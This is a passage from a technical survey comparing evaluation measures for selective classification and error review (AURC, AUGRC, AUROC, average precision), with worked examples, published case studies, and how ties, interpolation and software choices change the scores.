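Two years later, three of the four authors of that recommendation helped to write a critique of AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set out five requirements for a score that covers all thresholds:

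- **Task alignment:** the score responds to both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- **Monotonicity:** improving either of these while the other stays the same improves the score.
- **Ranking interpretability:** the score reflects how many swaps separate the ranking from the best possible one.
- **Flexibility about signals:** the score works with any risk signal, including one from outside the model.
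- **Flexibility about errors:** the score works with other measures of error than right or wrong.

AUROC fails on task alignment because it ignores accuracy. In their assessment, AURC fails on monotonicity and ranking interpretability because it gives too much weight to errors among the most confident outputs. They conclude that E-AURC and normalised AURC inherit both faults.

They illustrate the problem with three signals that each rank 20 predictions. The first two have the same accuracy and the same AUROC, but the second has a better AURC. The third has a lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than the first, and still a better AURC. Three rankings of 20 outputs with the same pattern, counted from the riskiest output, are:

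| Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 20 | 85% | 0.667 | 0.188 |
| 6, 7 and 10 | 85% | 0.667 | 0.072 |
| 6, 7, 8 and 11 | 80% | 0.656 | 0.101 |

In the first row, the error at place 20 is the most confident output, and it contributes 0.180 of the 0.188 AURC. A random ranking with three errors would average 0.15, so by AURC this signal is worse than chance, although it puts two of the three errors at the very top.

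Whether this is a fault depends on how one defines ranking quality. AURC always improves when a wrong output becomes right and the order stays the same, or when an error swaps places with the correct output directly above it. The first two rankings in the table differ by many swaps, some helpful and some harmful. The effects of these swaps cancel out in AUROC, which counts every swap equally, but not in AURC, which gives more weight to swaps at the confident end. Traub and colleagues measure ranking quality by AUROC, and their interpretability requirement is that all swaps count equally, so AURC necessarily fails both tests.

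Their practical evidence is stronger. On CIFAR-10, they compared two methods that change the classifier as well as the signal. The first, Deep Gamblers, trains the network to assign some probability to abstaining when it is unsure. The second uses the entropy of the prediction averaged over many runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC but worse AURC, mostly because the four most confident of its 446 errors produced sharp peaks in the risk-coverage curve at coverages below about 0.27. The most confident errors of both methods were on photographs that were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so a few labelling mistakes may have decided the comparison.

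They also compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, using AURC and their own measure, AUGRC. The top three differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable when they resampled the test data 500 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, for some of the methods, they had also chosen the training settings separately with each measure. An appendix ranks the methods on the original test sets with the same settings for both measures, and there the top three differ on only two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The choice of measure therefore matters on some datasets, but probably on fewer than five of the six.

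### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of outputs, N, instead of by the number of accepted outputs. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average of generalised risk over all coverages. Lower is better, and the value is never above one half.

For right-or-wrong outputs, AUGRC has a simple formula. Pick one output at random to set the threshold, then pick a second at random. AUGRC is the probability that the second output is wrong and more confident than the first. Both outputs are wrong with probability r², and in half of these cases the second is the more confident. With probability r(1 − r), the first is right and the second wrong, and the wrong one is then more confident with probability 1 − AUROC. Adding the two cases gives

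AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × r(1 − r) + r²/2

A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5, so its AUGRC is r/2, while the oracle's is r²/2. In the running example, chance is 0.10, A scores 0.08, B scores 0.06 and the oracle scores 0.02. On a finite list, these values are correct only if straight lines join the points of the curve. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), which uses AUGRC to choose between models, notes that simply summing the generalised risks adds r/(2N) and can change a comparison.

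AUGRC limits how much any single error can count. With 10,000 outputs, AURC gives an error on the most confident output nearly ten times the weight of an average error, while AUGRC gives it only twice the weight. In the example with 20 outputs, the first two rankings both have an AUGRC of 0.054, and the third, which has lower accuracy and AUROC, has an AUGRC of 0.075.

The generalised risk curve is the same as Malinin and Gales's earlier curve read in the opposite direction, because if people correct every rejected output, the only remaining errors are in the accepted outputs. Subtracting the oracle's AUGRC from the signal's AUGRC and dividing by the gap between the random and oracle values gives 2 × (1 − AUROC), so the rescaled AUGRC contains no information beyond AUROC.

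*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on predictions about rare diseases, uses two signals that are different readings of the same model's output. The signals share one error rate, so the formula implies that AUGRC must rank them in the same order as AUROC. The areas calculated from the formula matched the measured areas to within 0.00001. The paper therefore reports AUROC and does not count AUGRC as an independent check.

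### The case for AURC

The best argument for AURC is that selective risk is the risk that users of accepted outputs face. Traub and colleagues agree for a single threshold, because a patient whose automated diagnosis the system accepted wants to know how often accepted diagnoses are wrong. They argue that averaging over thresholds is different because, before anyone has set a threshold, the relevant risk is that any given case will become an undetected error.

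Generalised risk equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, so AURC averages selective risk with equal weight on every coverage, while AUGRC weights each coverage in proportion to its size. A system that accepts only the tenth of outputs it ranks safest, and gets half of those wrong, has a generalised risk of 0.05, the same as a system that accepts 90% of outputs with an error rate of 5.6%. Anyone who relies on the accepted outputs would consider the first system far worse. If a hospital plans to automate only the safest cases, confident errors will reach patients, so AURC's heavy penalty on them is appropriate.

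AUGRC's weights, however, are better for systems that accept most of their outputs. They also reduce the influence of mislabelled examples and of the noisy left end of the curve. When some coverages are irrelevant, Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only part of the range.

AUGRC also gives accuracy more weight relative to ranking quality than AURC does. A model with 20% errors and a perfect signal has an AUGRC of 0.02, which a model with a random signal would match with 4% errors. To match the first model's AURC, the second would have to reduce its errors to about 2%. Choosing between the two measures therefore means choosing how to weigh accuracy against ranking quality, a choice Jaeger and colleagues hoped researchers could avoid by using a single score.

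Since 2024, most papers have adopted one measure or the other without addressing the critique. For instance, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* describes AURC as a holistic measure of ranking robustness.

### What each measure can compare

These are the values for the running example, together with the retrained model that makes four errors and ranks them perfectly:

| Ranking | AURC | E-AURC | Normalised AURC | AUROC | AUGRC |
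|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two errors | 0.200 | 0.169 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.153 | 0.122 | 0.72 | 0.625 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Oracle, two errors | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model, four errors | 0.113 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |

When several signals rank the same outputs of one model, the error rate is fixed, so AURC, E-AURC, normalised AURC and the PRR of the remaining outputs all put the signals in the same order. AUROC, AUGRC and the original PRR also give the same order as one another, but it can differ from the AURC order. Reporting three measures from the same group therefore amounts to a single test of a signal. Reporting normalised AURC together with AUROC is more informative, because when the two order signals differently, the cause is usually a few very confident errors.

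An evaluator comparing whole systems, each with its own model and signal, needs a measure that includes the error rate, as AURC and AUGRC do. The retrained model scores worse than B on both of these, but perfectly on AUROC and normalised AURC. Reporting the error rate next to the score shows whether a system scored better because of its accuracy or its ranking.

AUROC and normalised AURC are better for comparing how well two models' signals rank their own errors. E-AURC is unsuitable for this, as the comparison of SwinTran and DenseNet121 showed. Even with AUROC, the model whose errors are easier to spot has an advantage that no rescaling can remove.

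All these comparisons treat every error as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, even though one makes much more harmful errors. It also constructs pairs in which the system with the better AURC is less useful once the harm of each error is taken into account. The first result holds for any area computed from the risk-coverage curve alone, so it also applies to AUGRC when predictions are scored only as right or wrong. Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring each error by its harm instead of as 1. AURC, AUGRC and both versions of the PRR allow this, but AUROC does not.

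## When the measures disagree

Ranking A has the higher average precision (AP), 0.625 to 0.417, but ranking B has the higher AUROC, 0.75 to 0.625, and the lower (better) AURC, 0.082 to 0.153. The measures disagree because they weight parts of the list differently, so the better ranking depends on how people will use it.

B is A with the error at place 1 moved down to place 3 and the error at place 8 moved up to place 4. The move down puts two pairs in the wrong order and the move up corrects four, so AUROC rises. The move down lowers AP by 0.333, and the move up raises it by only 0.125. AURC worsens by 0.024 with the move down and improves by 0.095 with the move up.

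### Where each measure puts its weight

A smaller change shows the pattern more clearly. The table keeps one error at place 4 of ten and moves the other up by a single place:

| Move | AP rises by | AUROC rises by | AURC falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| From place 2 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.0625 | 0.011 |
| From place 6 to 5 | 0.033 | 0.0625 | 0.020 |
| From place 10 to 9 | 0.011 | 0.0625 | 0.100 |

AP depends mostly on the risky end of the list, as the theorems of McDermott and colleagues would suggest. AURC depends mostly on the safe end, while AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of an error and a correct prediction.

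All three are also averages over review budgets. Let b be the share of outputs that people review, and recall the share of errors they catch at that budget. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, proved that

average recall over all budgets = r/2 + (1 − r) × AUROC

With linear interpolation between the cut-offs, average recall in the running example is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. AUROC gives an 80% budget the same weight as a 5% budget.

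Similar formulas hold for the other two measures on a long list. The errors that reviewers miss make up r × (1 − recall) of all outputs, and the accepted outputs make up 1 − b, so

AURC = r × average of (1 − recall)/(1 − b)

Precision is r × recall/b. Averaging it over the errors and integrating by parts gives

AP = (r/2) × (1 + average of (recall/b)²)

Lift, the ratio recall/b, is the number of errors reviewers catch divided by the number they would catch by picking outputs at random. It can be large only at small budgets, and squaring it gives those budgets even more weight. Catching half the errors in the riskiest 10% of outputs is a lift of 5, or 25 when squared, while catching 90% of them in the riskiest half is a lift of 1.8, or about 3.2 when squared. In AURC, dividing by 1 − b gives more weight to large budgets, so errors that reviewers still miss at a budget of 95% count 19 times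 as much as errors they miss at 5%.

### Two published cases

*B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) studies programs that decide whether a text is for or against something, such as vaccines. A separate language model rates the evidence for each possible stance from 0 to 3, without being given the stance the program chose. The risk score is the highest rating for any other stance minus the rating for the chosen one.

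They tested it on 5,206 texts from four datasets, with three base models, which makes 12 settings. One rival signal was predictive entropy, which is high when the base model spreads its probability over several stances. Another was a yes-or-no signal that flags a prediction unless its stance has more evidence than every other. These are averages over the 12 settings:

| | B-CARE | Predictive entropy | Yes-or-no signal |
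|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.735 | 0.719 | 0.654 |
| AP | 0.524 | 0.503 | 0.441 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.174 |
| Errors caught, 10% reviewed | 23.9% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| Errors caught, 20% reviewed | 41.1% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Errors caught, 30% reviewed | 54.4% | 51.3% | 48.3% |

B-CARE has the best AP of the 14 methods in the main comparison, but predictive entropy has a better E-AURC. These average gaps are small, but results differ widely between datasets. On AUROC, B-CARE was clearly better than entropy in four settings and clearly worse in four.

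Sabbaghan and Caragea also ranked the predictions by the probability that the separate language model gave to the chosen stance. This comparison is more convincing evidence that the measures disagree, because the two signals had almost the same AUROC (0.760 for B-CARE and 0.761 for the probability). B-CARE had the better AP (0.603 against 0.592) but the worse E-AURC (0.116 against 0.108). A likely reason is that B-CARE's score has only seven possible values. Many predictions share the lowest ones, so B-CARE cannot rank them against each other as the probability can.

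B-CARE and predictive entropy also flag partly different errors. The predictions that either signal ranks in its riskiest 20% contain 55.5% of the errors, although checking them all means checking more than 20% of predictions. Averaging each prediction's two ranks raised the mean AUROC to 0.760. When the better signal depends on the measure, combining the two may therefore be better than choosing one.

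#### Function calls

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, studied language models that act by calling software functions, for example to transfer money. They tested eight models on ten sets of requests, some of which combine others. Their main signals were:

- **Full likelihood:** how improbable the model found its own call, over all the tokens (pieces of text) in it.
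- **Restricted likelihood:** the same calculation over only the tokens where the model makes a real choice, such as a function's name or a value, leaving out those that the syntax dictates.
- **Semantic entropy:** how much ten sampled calls differ in meaning.

They scored these signals with AUROC, normalised AURC and a version of the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) that stops at a chosen rejection rate. On the set that combines all the answerable requests, the averages over the eight models were:

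| | AUROC | Normalised AURC (lower is better) | PRR up to 30% | PRR up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Restricted likelihood | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The restricted likelihood had a higher PRR than the full likelihood on all ten sets, at both limits. A significance test across the eight models found no difference in AUROC on any set. The median AUROC difference favoured the restricted version on four sets and the full version on four, and was zero on the other two. Ye and colleagues explain that AUROC covers the whole list, while their PRR covers only the most uncertain calls, where a system would decline to act.

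The contrast is weaker than it looks because the PRR figures are means over the models, while the AUROC differences are medians. The restricted version also has a higher mean AUROC on nine sets and ties on the tenth. If we rescale AUROC so that a random ranking scores 0 and the oracle 1, as in PRR, the average gain is about 0.03 on both AUROC and PRR up to 30%. The team also points out that the ten sets overlap, so ten wins out of ten are not independent results.

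The measures disagree more clearly about semantic entropy and the full likelihood. On all eight sets of answerable requests, semantic entropy had the higher PRR up to 30%, while the full likelihood had the better AUROC and normalised AURC. Their PRRs up to 50% were about level. Semantic entropy was therefore better at ordering the most suspicious calls and worse at ordering the rest. An example from Ye and colleagues may explain why. In it, the samples for a wrong call all had the same meaning. Such an error gets the lowest possible entropy and is ranked among the safest outputs.

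### Fixed review budgets

A team that knows its review budget can count the errors within that budget instead of averaging over all budgets. Randomly reviewing a share b of the outputs catches a share b of the errors on average. If b is smaller than the error rate r, even the oracle's recall is only b/r.

At a fixed budget, recall determines both precision and selective risk (the error rate among unreviewed answers), as the formulas above show. Gulati and Wunder therefore warn that recall and selective risk are not independent evidence. They also note that the same improvement in recall reduces selective risk more when errors are common, so these reductions can be compared only on the same set of outputs.

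An area under a curve cannot replace a count of the errors found within a given review budget. In the stance study, the yes-or-no signal scores worse than predictive entropy on AUROC, AP and E-AURC, yet people find more errors with it when they review 10% or 20% of the predictions. Even choosing by AP, which emphasises the top of the list, would give the worse signal for those budgets.

Gulati and Wunder found a similar gap when language models judged their own answers to mathematics problems. They compared the probability that the model gave to the verdict "yes, this is correct" with the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations while it judged. For one model and dataset, comparing AUROCs did not establish a difference between them. But when people could review only 5% of the answers, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Across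 three models and two datasets, its advantage at the same 5% limit ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points. The probe needs labelled answers from the same kind of task, and it ranked errors less well when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

Evaluators should choose the budget before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick the one at which their signal looks best.

#### The gain over random review

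Any review that corrects errors will improve accuracy, even if the reviewers pick outputs at random. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports this random-review baseline for a system that extracts data from reports of clinical trials into a table with 133 columns. Two language-model agents fill in the table separately, one given the whole report and the other searching it, and a third agent chooses the final values. The system flags a cell for review if the first two agents disagree, or if a further check of the cited page does not reproduce the value. It flags 15.6% of the cells.

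| System | No review | 15.6% reviewed at random | Flagged 15.6% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviSearch | 91.70% | 93.00% | 95.22% |
| Most accurate single agent | 92.27% | 93.47% | – |

Reviewing the flagged cells raises accuracy by 3.52 points, but 1.30 of those would come from reviewing a random 15.6% of the cells. The signal adds the other 2.22 points. The advantage over the most accurate single agent is smaller, at 1.75 points, because EviSearch is slightly less accurate than that agent before review.

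The flagged cells contain 40% of the errors, a lift of about 2.6, and 27% of the flagged cells are wrong. These figures imply that about 10.5% of all cells have an error, so a perfect signal could flag every error within the same review budget. The actual signal achieves about a third of the possible gain over random review. When people review 63.4% of the cells, accuracy reaches 98.04%, compared with about 97.0% for random review, so the signal's advantage falls to about 1.1 points.

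Ahuja and colleagues assume that reviewers correct every wrong cell they see, so the accuracies after review are upper limits. A language model scored each value by comparing it with a clinician's.

The chance baseline depends on whether the system drops the risky outputs or a person corrects them. On one set of function calls, Ye and colleagues raised accuracy from 79% to 86% by declining the 30% of calls with the highest restricted likelihood scores. Declining calls at random would leave accuracy at 79%. If a person had instead corrected a random 30% of the calls, accuracy would have risen to about 85%.

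#### Unequal budgets

Comparing how many errors two systems catch is fair only if both send the same share of cases to review. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tests systems that predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation and send doubtful cases to a lawyer. Tuning raised the share of errors sent to review from 72.1% to 96.3%.

Before tuning, 14.1% of the accepted predictions were wrong, and these errors made up 3.8% of all cases, so the system must have accepted about 27% of the cases and sent 73% to review. Random review of 73% would have caught 73% of the errors, so the untuned system did no better than chance. The same calculation shows that the tuned system sent about 84% to review. It beat chance by about 12 points, half the 24-point difference in the raw comparison.

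### Errors with unequal costs

The result also depends on which errors count. In the Pali translation study, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, the 20% budget would catch an estimated 40.0% of major errors but only 30.5% of all errors, major and minor. Including minor errors lowers the lift from 2.0 to 1.5, but it raises precision from about 6% to 19% because minor errors are much more common than major ones.

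Counting only major errors is a crude way to account for severity, since it gives every error a weight of either 0 or 1. *UtilityBench* gives each question its own weight. AURC, AUROC and AP cannot reflect these differences, because swapping a low-weight error with a high-weight one leaves the positions of the errors in the ranking unchanged.

Suppose one of the two errors in ranking A does ten times as much harm as the other. AURC is 0.153 whichever of them is at place 1, because it counts each error as 1. A harm-weighted AURC counts them as 10 and 1 instead. It is 0.24 if the more harmful error is at place 1, where a reviewer would find it immediately, and 1.44 if that error is at place 8. AURC's position weights average one, so a random ranking scores, on average, the total harm divided by the number of outputs. That is 11/10 = 1.1, which makes the first arrangement far better than chance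 and the second worse.

Cost-weighted AURC has its own fault, because it ignores the value of a correct answer. UtilityBench gives an example with two answers:

| Probability of being right | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Expected utility counts a correct answer as 1 and subtracts the cost of a wrong one. Ranking by expected cost alone would make the system accept the answer that is almost certainly wrong before the one that is probably right. For error review, this can be fixed by adding 1 to the cost of each error to account for the missing correct answer. The costs become 1.1 and 2, and the expected costs 0.99 and 0.20, so the reviewer would first check the answer that is almost certainly wrong.

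Costs also change the threshold for accepting an answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, L the cost of an error and C the cost of declining a question that has an answer, then answering is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average and declining is worth −C. Answering is better when

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

With C = 2, the threshold is 50% for an error with a penalty of 5 and 86% for one with a penalty of 20. Chow's rule for character recognition used the same threshold for every character because it gave every misreading the same penalty. When penalties differ, the threshold varies, so calibration matters as well as ranking.

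The harm an error does is hard to measure. For UtilityBench, language models compared four questions at a time and picked the one where a failure would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. On 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.71 with a ranking based on the judgements of 25 people.

The benchmark's own measure, UtilityAUC, averages utility as the system declines fewer questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 answered almost the same share of the answerable questions correctly (60.6% and 60.5%) but had UtilityAUCs of 0.820 and 0.748. Gemini also declined more of the unanswerable questions (90.4% compared with 82.1%), so the difference in UtilityAUC does not show how much the penalties in the utility score matter.

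### Errors that review cannot fix

Finding an error helps only if someone can act on it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. They made the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by changing a number or overstating how widely a finding applies. A reviewer can correct a changed number from the table, but an overstated claim may have no single obvious correction.

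They compared a queue ordered by risk with one ordered by risk × ease of correction × impact, both with a budget of 144 reviews:

| Queue | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Risk only | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Risk, ease of correction and impact | 60.0% | 71.6% |

With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, any queue would leave at least 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. The risk-only queue came close to this limit, since about 142 of its 144 answers were wrong. But only about 43 of them were repairable under the study's rules, compared with 32 for random review and 102 for the other queue. The two designed queues would have had almost the same precision and recall.

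The size of this effect depends heavily on the experiment's design. Park and colleagues set the ease of correction by hand for each type of error and used fixed rules to decide which errors were repairable. Under those rules, every changed number was repairable and no overstated claim was. When they raised the two ratings behind the ease of correction by 0.2 each, the advantage disappeared (88.8% left after repair, compared with 88.1% for risk only). The queue that led to more repairs also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. The experiment shows that the riskiest outputs aren't always the most useful to review, but it can't show how often this happens in practice.

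The same problem arises when the model makes a second attempt. The attempt may correct a wrong answer, leave it wrong or replace a right answer with a wrong one, so answers would ideally be ranked by the expected change in correctness. Gulati and Wunder replaced 10% of the answers with the majority vote of several new attempts. In both of their experiments, choosing those answers with the probe gave higher accuracy than using the same computation on randomly chosen ones. The probe beat the model's own verdict only where that verdict was the weaker signal.

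### Choosing a measure

In this table, b is the share of outputs reviewed, r the base rate and N the number of outputs.

| Use | Measure | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| A known number of checks | Share of errors caught | b |
| The same, when reviewers correct every error they see | Accuracy after review | 1 − r × (1 − b) |
| A small budget of uncertain size | AP | r on long lists, higher on short ones |
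| A budget that could be anything | AUROC | 0.5 |
| Accepting only the safest outputs | AURC | r |
| Accepting most outputs | AUGRC | r/2 |
| Errors with different costs | Cost-weighted AURC | Total cost of the errors divided by N |
| Errors that reviewers can only sometimes fix | Number of errors repaired | b × number of repairable errors |

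## Ties, integration ranges and software

Two evaluators can apply the same measure to the same signal and get different results, because programs differ in how they order outputs with equal scores, how they join the points of a curve, and where they start it. These choices matter most for signals with many ties. The extreme case is a constant signal, which gives every output the same score. It carries no information, so any sound method should rate it at chance level.

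On the ten outputs of the running example, two of which are errors, a constant signal can earn all of these scores:

| Measure | Treatment of the ties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AP | One threshold per distinct score | 0.20 |
| AP | Average over all orders | 0.37 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Straight line from recall 0, precision 1 | 0.60 |
| AP | File order, errors ranked riskiest | 1.00 |
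| AP | File order, errors ranked safest | 0.16 |
| AURC | Average over all orders | 0.20 |
| AURC | File order, errors accepted last | 0.03 |
| AURC | File order, errors accepted first | 0.49 |

In the first row, all ten outputs pass the only threshold at once, so recall jumps from 0 to 1 at a precision of 0.2. The 0.37 is the exact chance level of AP when there are no ties. The 0.60 is the average height of a straight line that falls from a precision of 1 to 0.2.

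The file-order scores arise when a program sorts the outputs but leaves tied ones in the order they have in the file. That order is often far from random, for instance when a team saves the wrong and right answers separately and then joins the two files. The same file can improve a signal's score on one measure and worsen it on another. If the errors come first in the file, a program that sorts from the riskiest output gives the constant signal a perfect AP of 1.00, while one that sorts from the most confident output gives it the worst possible AURC, 0.49. AUROC avoids the problem if the program counts each tied pair as one half, because the constant signal then scores 0.5 on any file.

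### Where ties come from

Language models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, so many answers share a score of 90% or 95%. A yes-or-no flag has only two values, and the share of five attempts that agree on the most common answer has at most five. One of the scores in *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), a paper on errors in databases of linked facts, takes only three values. Even a classifier's probabilities can tie, because the computer may round several very confident ones to exactly 1. Those ties fall among the predictions ranked safest, where AURC gives errors the most weight.

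The usual formulas don't cover tied confidences. Luo and colleagues assume in theirs that no two confidences are equal. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) defines AURC by sorting answers in descending order of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, but gives no rule for ties.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model states three levels of confidence for the ten outputs:

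| Stated confidence | Outputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 |

AURC can be anywhere from 0.095 to 0.314, depending on the order within each group. Chance is 0.2, so the file order alone can make this signal look much better or much worse than chance.

### The expected risk within a tied group

The remedy for AURC is to average over every order of the tied outputs, which takes one line of algebra and no simulation. Suppose the system has already accepted b outputs, E_b of them errors, and now comes to a tied group of m outputs with e errors. If it accepts j of the group at random, each error in the group is among those j with probability j/m. The number of accepted outputs is fixed, so the expected selective risk is

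(E_b + j × e/m) / (b + j)

AURC is then the mean of these expected risks. In the example, the risk is 0.2 at each of the first five steps, then 0.167, 0.143, 0.125, 0.167 and 0.2. The mean is 0.180, slightly better than chance.

This rule gives every output in a tied group the average of the weights for the places the group occupies. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses it to compare signals for an image classifier, so that AURC doesn't depend on the order of the test images. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* averages the weights of AUGRC in the same way. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* gives the formula above and warns that sorting tied outputs by correctness would artificially improve the result. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) approximates the rule's result by breaking ties at random and averaging over 50 draws.

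#### Two conventions for AP

There are two reasonable ways to handle ties in AP, and they can give quite different results. The step-wise version uses one threshold per distinct score, so every error in a tied group gets the precision calculated after the whole group is included. This suits a system that must send the whole group to review or none of it. The other version averages AP over all possible orders within the tied groups, as if reviewers worked through each group in random order. The signal with three confidence levels has an AP of 0.35 under the first version and 0.50 under the second.

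The two versions also have different chance levels. Averaging over orders keeps the exact chance level of an untied list, 0.371 here, whatever the ties. The chance level of the step-wise version depends on the sizes of the tied groups. It is 0.20 for a constant signal, 0.371 for a signal without ties, and 0.298 for groups of two, three and five outputs, as in the example. An evaluator who compared the step-wise score of 0.35 with 0.371 would wrongly conclude that the signal was worse than chance. Comparing it with the base rate of 0.2 would make the signal look better than it is. The right chance level for any pattern of ties is the average score over random shuffles of the error labels, with the risk scores held fixed.

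### Straight lines in precision-recall space

Points on an ROC curve can be joined with straight lines, because a system can reach any point on the line between two thresholds by tossing a weighted coin to decide which to apply. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explained why this isn't true of precision and recall. Varying the coin's weight changes the expected numbers of errors found and false alarms linearly, but precision depends on their ratio, so it follows a curve.

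In their example, one threshold finds 5 of 20 positives with 5 false alarms, and a looser one finds 10 with 30 false alarms. The looser threshold therefore adds five false alarms for each extra positive. An intermediate threshold that finds 7 positives should then have 15 false alarms and a precision of 7/22, or 0.318, whereas a straight line between the two points on the precision-recall curve gives 0.40.

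Straight-line interpolation overstates the area under a precision-recall curve most when two points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, in which the curve's only known point has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Interpolating the counts of true and false positives from there to full recall gives an area of 0.031, while drawing a straight line gives 0.50.

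The constant signal has the same problem. Checking five of the ten outputs at random finds one of the two errors on average, a precision of 0.2. But a straight line from precision 1 to precision 0.2 gives a precision of 0.6 when half the errors are found. Interpolating the counts gives a flat line at 0.2.

Straight lines overstate the area only where they join distant points, which is mostly where many outputs tie. On a list without ties, they give an area no higher than AP, because each line starts from the lower precision just before an error. Ranking A falls from 0.625 to 0.598 and ranking B from 0.417 to 0.292. The constant signal, which carries no information, therefore scores higher than both, at 0.600.

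#### Current software

scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, made this mistake in its own AP function until version 0.19. Dingwall, in *Stepping away from linear interpolation*, pointed out that the old method systematically rewarded models with few distinct scores when negatives outnumber positives. The current documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* defines the step-wise version and warns that straight lines "can be too optimistic".

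The old result is still easy to reproduce by accident. scikit-learn's `sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_curve` adds a final point at recall 0 and precision 1, which corresponds to no threshold, so that the plot starts on the vertical axis. The library's general area function, `auc`, joins points with straight lines. Someone who passes the precision-recall curve to `auc` gets 0.60 for the constant signal, while `average_precision_score` returns 0.20.

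The scikit-learn user guide also gives the share of positives as the AP of random predictions, which is exact only for a constant score.

Readers cannot tell from the measure's name which method was used to compute it. The TorchMetrics library's documentation page, *Average Precision*, defines the step-wise version and then describes it as equivalent to the area under the precision-recall curve.

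#### Disagreement among ten tools

Ten popular tools for computing the area under the precision-recall curve, used in more than 3,000 published studies, give different values. In their August 2023 versions, some joined tied groups with straight lines, and some always started the curve at a precision of 1. Others left out part of the curve or some of its points, or ranked tied items by their order in the file. Most of the tools gave identical values for AUROC.

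One test used a yes-or-no prediction of whether each of 836,148 blood cells was a certain type of immune cell. The ten tools returned six different areas under the curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. Only one threshold splits yes-or-no predictions into two groups, so almost all of the difference comes from how the tools drew the rest of the curve.

The choice of tool can also change which classifier ranks first. Some tools offer more than one way to calculate the area, which gave 14 methods for scoring the entries in two medical prediction contests. In the contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first by three methods, tenth by four and last by seven. The areas from PerfMeas and MLeval had a correlation of −0.76, so a team that did well by one tool tended to do badly by the other. The choice of method mattered less in the contest to diagnose bowel disease, where the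 leading entry came first by eight methods and second by six.

The pregnancy result is partly a worst case, because PerfMeas is sensitive to the order of the input and the files listed the positives first, the most favourable order for a signal with ties. In a fourth test, on 29 methods for finding which genes a protein controls, step-wise areas and areas from interpolated counts agreed well but differed substantially from areas computed with straight lines. For most purposes, avoiding methods that use straight lines or depend on file order matters more than choosing among the rest.

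### Where the risk-coverage curve begins and ends

Selective risk has no value at zero coverage, because the system has accepted nothing. Gogulapati leaves it undefined and never replaces it with zero. But a program that computes an area has to start somewhere, and there are several conventions in use:

| Calculation | Ranking A | Ranking B | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the N risks | 0.153 | 0.082 | 0.200 |
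| Straight lines from coverage 1/N to 1 | 0.143 | 0.072 | 0.180 |
| The same, divided by the width 1 − 1/N | 0.159 | 0.079 | 0.200 |
| Straight lines from coverage 0, with zero risk there | 0.143 | 0.072 | 0.190 |

Only the first and third calculations have a chance level equal to the base rate. The differences shrink roughly as 1/N, so they seldom matter on a test set of thousands but can matter on a small one.

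TorchUncertainty, a library for evaluating uncertainty estimates, contains three of these conventions in *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.risk_coverage*. Its documentation includes an example with three predictions, of which the least confident is wrong. The documented formula, the mean of the N risks, gives 0.111. The function itself joins the risks with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the coverage range, so it returns 0.083. The plotting function omits the division and would print 5.56% on the chart. The code also sorts the predictions without a rule for ties.

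#### One point per threshold

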